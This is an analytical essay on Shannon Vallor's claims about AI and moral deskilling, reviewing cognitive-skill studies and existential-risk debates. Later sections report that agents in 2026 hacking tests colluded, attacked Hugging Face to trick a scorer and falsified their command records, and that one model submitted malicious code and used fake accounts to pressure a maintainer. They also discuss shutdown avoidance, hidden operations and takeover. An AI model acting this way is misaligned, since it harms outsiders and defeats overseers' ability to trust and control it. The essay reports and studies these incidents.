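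The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilization advances as people become able to perform more important operations without thinking about them. Vallor agrees about mathematical techniques that save effort for higher-order thinking. But if a machine can imitate the result of any thought process, people have to decide which thinking to keep doing themselves. The climbing comparison is most convincing for the kinds of problems the thinker will face again. Somebody who works at an observatory on the summit can reasonably take the cable car every day, but a person who asks a chatbot how to repair a damaged friendship, one of Vallor's examples, will have to repair other friendships later.

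Vallor connects this to autofabrication, which Ortega described as being an engineer of oneself. She thinks autofabrication takes empty time. If a screen had filled her own childhood afternoons, she thinks, she might never have picked up her mother's guitar. She compares digital life to Tetris, in which the player hurries to fit each falling block into a gap. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because it produces content as well as delivering it.

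Vallor ends the lecture by discussing storytelling. Like the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, she believes that people become stable, self-aware selves partly by telling stories about their lives. She describes products that will record a person's working week or family holiday, summarize the highlights, write the diary entry, suggest what to do next and, before long, do it. Each step saves time, but the user decides less about what the experience meant. She also cites an article in *The Atlantic* in which professors worry that some students at elite universities can no longer follow a long narrative.

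The professors' worry is anecdotal, and Vallor says she and others had noticed the problem for some time, so chatbots can't be the original cause. As with the care robot, much depends on what people would otherwise have done. Most people never kept a diary, so an automatic one takes no practice away from them, and a person might hand over the holiday summary to have time for the guitar. Vallor expects more content to fill the time instead, but she can't establish that prediction about behaviour from her account of selfhood.

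### Evidence about cognitive skills

Researchers have tested the effects of AI on cognitive skills much more than its effects on moral ones. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants had an AI assistant that already knew the correct answers, and the rest worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Wrong answers cost participants nothing, so the team treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up. The results for the last three problems were:

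| Experiment | People recruited | Task | Solved: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2 | 667 | Fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3 | 201 | Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The team excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could help weak participants solve three, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the team first tested everyone without AI and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

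How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated, although the groups had done about equally well on the opening test.

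A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to have made anyone forget fractions. The control group had just worked through a series of problems unaided and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the AI group had not really practised. The experiments therefore give more support to the early steps of Vallor's argument, in which people who don't practise fail to improve, than to the claim that established skills fade. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up over months of use. The results on giving up may be the most relevant to Vallor, since persistence is closer to character than arithmetic is, although skipping a fraction problem in a paid online study is a very minor failure of character.

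The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to find growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies they performed without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. The result justifies running a better study, but it is only weak evidence that the doctors lost skill.

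Trials of AI in teaching have had mixed results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Over eight weeks, Google and its partner Fab AI asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. According to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, students worked on understanding concepts rather than just looking for answers in over 90% of conversations. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its trial plan in advance.

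Bastani and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, an experiment with high school students that Liu and colleagues cite. Help from the language model GPT-4 during mathematics practice made students do worse when they later worked alone. A tutor version built to support learning partly reduced the harm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed the AI tools. That trial measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students could not use AI to raise their scores.

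These trials differ in students, subjects and measures, so they can't show exactly what separates a helpful tutor from a harmful one. They do show that some uses of AI don't make people worse at thinking, and Vallor doesn't claim otherwise. She said in her lecture that designers could build AI tools that leave people room to reason, and complained that most tools just give them answers.

### Evidence about moral skill

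In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The researchers trace the idea of moral deskilling partly to Vallor and describe the literature on it as "dominated by conceptual and narrative reviews". They mention one classroom study, which was not fully randomized and found a modest effect. They were looking specifically for harm, so the small amount of evidence they found about moral skill is telling, but it doesn't show that the harm isn't happening, because hardly anyone has studied it.

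*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while pushing people's ratings of an immoral event up or down. Lasting changes of this kind are a good reason to worry about who writes a chatbot's instructions. But the experiment measured changes in people's moral opinions, not in how well they judge. People can change their moral opinions without becoming worse at moral judgment, and sometimes they do so because their judgment has improved.

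The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, argues that the technology is too new and powerful for anyone to wait for a long-term study of its effects on moral skill. It proposes philosophical analysis and experiments in social psychology instead. Researchers could test the effects more directly by following trainee nurses on wards with and without care robots, then asking patients how well each nurse responded to their distress when no robot was there. Until someone runs such a study, the case for moral deskilling rests mainly on an analogy with other skills.

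The analogy is reasonable, but it could overstate or understate the risk to moral skill. Moral practice is harder to remove than practice with fractions, because almost every conversation provides some. A person who asks a chatbot to write an apology still has to face the friend who receives it. But feedback on moral skill is slower and vaguer. A wrong answer to a fraction problem is easy to identify, while a friend who receives a fluent, impersonal apology may say thank you and then call less often.

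### Will people simply adjust?

Story expects people to outgrow their confusion about chatbots, as they outgrew their early mistakes about photographs. This is a good answer to the fear that people will keep mistaking chatbots for minds. It is a much weaker answer to the worry that they will lose practice, because a person can understand a tool and still lose a skill by using it. For example, many drivers who use satellite navigation never learn the streets, even though they know it has no mind.

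Story also argues more broadly that people adjust how they use a new medium once they understand it. They could also adjust when a technology takes away practice they used to get. When machines took over heavy labour, some people began to exercise on purpose, and chess players still train for hours although a phone can beat them. A society that valued moral skill might likewise find ways to keep practising it.

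A decline in moral perception may be harder to notice than a decline in fitness or chess skill. People who stop exercising get out of breath on the stairs, and chess players whose skills decline lose more games. Someone whose moral perception has weakened may notice fewer of the situations that call for a response, and so have less reason to think anything is wrong. Other people would have to point it out, and they may be using the same AI tools. The history of photography gives little guidance about this kind of loss.

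### Vallor's remedies

Vallor does not ask people to give up AI. She told her Edinburgh audience that people should have an argument for using it before they do, particularly if they could do the work themselves. The argument for AlphaFold is easy to make because it may have saved decades. When a doctoral student asked about using AI to make university courses less Eurocentric, Vallor answered that it could help, but that a lecturer who let it rebuild the syllabus could easily change the course without gaining any new understanding.

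Vallor's model for good use of AI is Prudentia, who, unlike Narcissus, looks into her mirror selectively to learn from it, and then has to decide what to do. A hospital could follow Prudentia's example by using AI to find out which patients' complaints its staff tend to dismiss, and then having the staff discuss why. This would be a case of upskilling, because the staff would get more moral practice than before.

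Vallor also wants developers to design AI around restraint, restoration and care, ideals that Story thinks designers undervalue. Liu and colleagues observe that a good mentor knows when not to help, which is a practical form of restraint. A tutor could do this by offering a hint before an answer. In their second experiment, the people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. However, the researchers expect such features to be only "band-aids" as long as people are tempted to hand over the work. They want developers to design for what people can later do without AI, as well as what they can do with it.

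Reviewers have found Vallor's remedies vague. Lee writes that her recommendations sometimes lack "concrete institutional or design prescriptions", and Smith and Bakiner expect readers to ask what practical wisdom means when she offers so little guidance on governing AI. They reply that nobody should ask too much of one book, and that an awareness of human worth and limitations has to come before any legal or technical model. Lee thinks Vallor's diagnosis calls less for technical fixes than for long-term moral education, through institutions that train citizens to imagine and choose their own futures.

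The reply is fair to the book, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A nurse doesn't choose whether her hospital buys robots, and neither moral education nor an awareness of human worth will restore her hours with patients. *Rituals and Machines* similarly argues that treating deskilling as a matter of individual effort exaggerates how freely people choose their technology. It adds that designers have less control over social practices than philosophers tend to assume. It proposes building rituals into dealings with machines, drawing on Confucian *li*, the shared rituals that teach people how to behave in their various roles. A voice assistant that answered children only when they asked politely might be a small example.

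Vallor has proposed some institutional changes, including collective ownership of publicly funded data and greater independence for universities from the large AI companies. These concern who controls AI more than who gets to practise moral skills. The most useful rule for protecting that practice comes from her earlier work, where she holds that the design and use of technology should not interfere with people's chances to acquire moral skills. A hospital could apply this rule before buying a care robot by listing the tasks the robot would take over, asking experienced nurses which ones had taught them the most, and keeping those for trainees.

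## Her critique of existential-risk arguments about AI

Vallor thinks that people losing the habit of judging for themselves is a greater danger than a machine uprising. Many AI researchers disagree about the uprising. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gathered signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*. In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor writes that warnings of this kind "profoundly misunderstand the risk AI poses to humanity", a passage quoted in a review in the magazine Comment. Her case combines five claims:

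1. Today's AI is not on a path to AGI, and the threat from AGI is negligible.
2. People who fear an AI takeover are projecting human histories of domination onto machines.
3. Calling AI "superhuman" reduces people to performers of tasks.
4. Extinction warnings, and the longtermist philosophy behind some of them, draw money and power to those who already have them.
5. The real existential danger is that people will give up judging and choosing for themselves.

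The claims are largely independent, so someone can accept the last one and still worry about extinction.

### Mirrors and the path to AGI

Smith and Bakiner take the word "negligible" from Vallor's discussion of AGI. Her main reason is the mirror argument, that reflecting human thought ever more accurately will never amount to thinking. She also considers AI systems fragile. According to Comment, she writes that they "can't think their way out of a paper bag" and that their performance can decay quickly when real-world data differ from their training data. In December 2024 she told Nautilus that AI companies were "nowhere near" AGI.

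Vallor uses an older definition of AGI, under which it would have everything a human mind has, including self-awareness. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor calls this change a bait-and-switch. She complained to Nautilus that the target is now "something that your boss can replace you with", and that such a system could be as mindless as a toaster.

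She may be right that nobody is close to building a machine with a human kind of mind. But a machine with no more awareness than a toaster would still be extremely powerful if it could do most of the world's paid work, including writing software and running laboratories. Its effects would depend on what it did, whether or not it was aware of doing it. The remark about the paper bag is also harder to defend after the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. Researchers still disagree about how far present methods can go, but a lack of conscious experience would not by itself make the threat negligible.

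### Would a machine want to dominate?

Story reports that Vallor traces fears of an AI takeover, such as those of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, to colonial anxieties about power. The idea seems to be that people from societies that conquered others expect a stronger intelligence to do the same to them. Vallor sees no reason why AGI would want to dominate anyone. She instead imagines an intelligence that is silly, curious and playful, which Story considers one of the most inspiring parts of her book.

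Some academic writing fits her diagnosis. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that human-like and speculative pictures of AI prevailed. One paper stipulated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". However, the origin of a fear doesn't tell us whether it is justified.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) also doesn't require a machine that has feelings or wants to dominate. He holds that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any final goal, including a trivial one such as making paperclips. A capable system would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with most goals. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. People also need resources and might want to switch the system off, so they could become obstacles to it.

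A better reply to Bostrom is that a system can find power useful without seizing all of it. The philosopher Rory Svarc compares AI systems to countries, which often have conflicting goals and seek power but rarely destroy one another. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that countries deter each other because their strength is roughly comparable, while people might be unable to deter far more powerful AI systems. They accept that some versions of instrumental convergence may fail if one assumes nothing about an AI's goals. They treat it as one of several considerations that make people less likely to succeed in aligning powerful AI with human values, a modest conclusion that still challenges the word "negligible".

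### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided evidence of how AI agents, models that can run commands and carry out long tasks, behave when pursuing a goal. In the first, OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit software weaknesses and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks in the test set, ExploitGym, were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified part of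 the record of their own commands, though only on a small scale.

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

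AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This supports Vallor's view that a model isn't committed to the reasons it gives. But it is also worrying, because a system that can state the right moral judgment and then act against it is more dangerous than one that acts on the judgments it states.

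The incidents are good evidence for part of Bostrom's argument. The agents had narrow goals and used deception and attacks on outsiders to pursue them, which can be explained without supposing that they hated people or wanted to rule them. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted lasting control over anything, or that they could have kept it if people had tried to stop them. Both also occurred in hacking tests, where the agents had been assigned to break into things. Agents doing a company's accounts might be less inclined to break into another company.

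Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she thinks it plausible that such an operation could grow into a takeover. The 50% figure is only an impression, and several difficult steps separate a hidden operation from control of governments. Her more persuasive point is that these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though later agents might make more.

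Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Vallor would presumably agree, and wanting a more careful word is reasonable. But the AISI incident is no less worrying when described without any words for mental states, as software sending malicious code to a stranger.

### "Superhuman" AI and the exchange with Yoshua Bengio

Vallor's third claim comes from an argument she had with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who warns lawmakers that people risk "losing control to superhuman AIs". Her Noema essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) gives only her account of the argument.

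Vallor and Bengio met at a machine learning conference in September 2023. Vallor gave a keynote criticizing talk of superhuman AI, and Bengio followed with a presentation that used the term heavily. During questions, she asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She also asked whether the label hid what people care about in being human. Before she had finished, he demanded, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations as a brain.

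Later in the session, Bengio asked to return to her question and seemed to want a more conciliatory tone and some common ground. Vallor says he still would not agree that people are more than machines for completing tasks, though she isn't sure he really believes that they are only that. She left thinking that they disagreed about human beings, not about what machine learning models can do.

Vallor shares Bengio's concern about putting powerful but unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence systems, and thinks governments urgently need to govern it better. By her account, he admits that today's AI tools are as mindless as a toaster. She accepts that brains may perform some kind of biological computation, although she thinks computational theories of the mind are mistaken or incomplete.

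The words Vallor quotes from Bengio don't commit him to the view she attributes to him. He asked whether silicon could do what a brain does, and someone who thinks it could may also think that brains love, grieve and make art. On his website, as Vallor quotes it, he defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". This definition describes performance and leaves open what else people do. Vallor finds it vague and asks whether everything people do counts as a task. This is a fair question, since playing with a child is an intelligent activity but has no solution.

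She also argues that "superhuman" means human, but more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, doubts and grieves as well as flies, whereas a rocket only flies. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. She is probably right that "better than people at most tasks" would be a clearer phrase, but an AI could be dangerous without being superhuman in her sense, so the choice of word doesn't affect whether Bengio's warning is correct.

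Her claim is more convincing as a claim about how people come to see themselves. She writes that when she tells an audience that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone is likely to answer seriously, "But so are we." She connects this to the industrial habit of treating workers as inefficient machines, which labour and human rights movements have resisted for centuries. Her evidence is anecdotal, and some people may have held this view long before chatbots. Still, an employer who measures teachers only by their output will miss much of what good teachers do, and definitions of intelligence based on economic value encourage that mistake.

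### Longtermism, money and power

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as present ones and could be far more numerous. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, and might seem a better use of money than a hospital. Vallor, quoted in Comment, objects that on this reasoning "far future threats, even highly speculative ones like AGI, simply dwarf" the most urgent needs of people alive now. According to Story, she thinks programmes that redirect charitable money to AI research only consolidate power and increase inequality.

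Tiny, invented probabilities multiplied by enormous populations deserve distrust, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. If AI killed everyone within a few decades, it would kill people alive today, and objecting to that requires no calculation about the distant future.

The evidence about money and power is mixed. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026), Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story on the public. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on existential risk seldom considered the power of large technology companies. But they also describe a Californian bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, that would have required safety testing and made AI companies legally liable. The governor rejected it in 2024. Extinction warnings can impress investors, but they can also lead to laws that the companies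 would find costly. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

Vallor harshly criticizes technology leaders. In passages Hudson collects, she describes them as "powerful men who see themselves as a natural elite", says they have rebranded the pursuit of wealth and influence as altruism, and compares them to the settlers who colonized Indigenous lands in America. Hudson objects that portraying them as villains obscures complicated moral, social and political issues. This is a good objection, especially since Vallor has a better explanation available. She has said that people in Silicon Valley with good aims struggle against economic and political incentives, and these would cause trouble even if every executive were decent.

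Some of Vallor's anger is directed at billionaires who think that creating digital minds might be a worthier goal than "sustaining a world for imperfect people". Dan Hendrycks shares this complaint, even though he co-founded the Center for AI Safety and is one of the best-known advocates of extinction warnings. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Vallor's description fits some people in the industry, but it is a mistake to apply it to everyone who fears an AI takeover.

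### Do the two worries compete?

In September 2025, Vallor told Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church that AI "isn't going to rise up and take over the world, or exterminate us". She said the real threat was that other people would exploit the illusion of a thinking machine to manipulate and control us, and that many people were already losing their ability to think and judge freely. She had earlier told Nautilus that AI posed "a fairly imminent threat to the existential significance of human life".

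Vallor uses "existential" to refer to whether people will still make their own lives through their choices, which is different from its meaning in the extinction debate. This concern goes back to her idea of autofabrication. Humanity could survive for a million years and still lose this ability. If the loss were drastic and permanent, it would also count as an existential risk on the usual definition, but Vallor hopes that it can be reversed. The philosopher Albert Borgmann thought that microwave ovens had made people value cooking again, and she expects something similar to happen with human creativity and judgment. Extinction can't be reversed, which is a reason to take it seriously even if it is much less likely.

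The two worries compete for attention and funding. Virginia Dignum, who writes about AI governance, titled a September 2026 essay "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might" (listed on her site, *Thinking in Public*). A parliamentary committee that spends its year on extinction has less time for parole algorithms. But the two worries overlap as accounts of what could go wrong.

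*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, treats an incremental loss of human influence as an existential risk, even without a sudden takeover or a hostile machine. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces more and more of that contribution, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people have less power to make them respond. Each replacement may look reasonable at the time. For example, a company that keeps human managers could lose to a competitor that replaces them with AI.

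Vallor starts with individuals who let a tool choose for them, while Kulveit and colleagues start with institutions that no longer need people. The problem they describe is harder to solve by improving people's character, because those who hold back lose out to competitors. But Vallor's work on moral deskilling adds to their account, since people who have stopped practising judgment would be slower to notice that they were losing influence, and less able to use it well if they got it back.

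Slow risks are also hard to regulate. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's point about the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. If the danger builds gradually, no single development raises the risk by much, so the principle never clearly applies. The same is true of Vallor's concern, since nobody gives up their judgment by asking a chatbot one question. Cappelen and colleagues add that a slow process can end suddenly, because AI systems might accumulate power over many years before using it against people.

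Cotra's takeover scenario depends on a gradual surrender of this kind. In it, AI companies hand more and more work to agents, and governments and armies come to depend on the same systems. A takeover would be harder if people still understood that work and could do it themselves. Keeping skilled people in charge of important decisions would therefore help with both dangers.

Other safety measures could reduce one danger and increase the other. In scalable oversight, an active area of research, weaker AI systems that people trust help to control stronger ones. If it works, it could make a takeover less likely, since no human team can read everything that thousands of agents write. But it would also have machines decide which conduct is suspicious, so the people who used to decide would get less practice.
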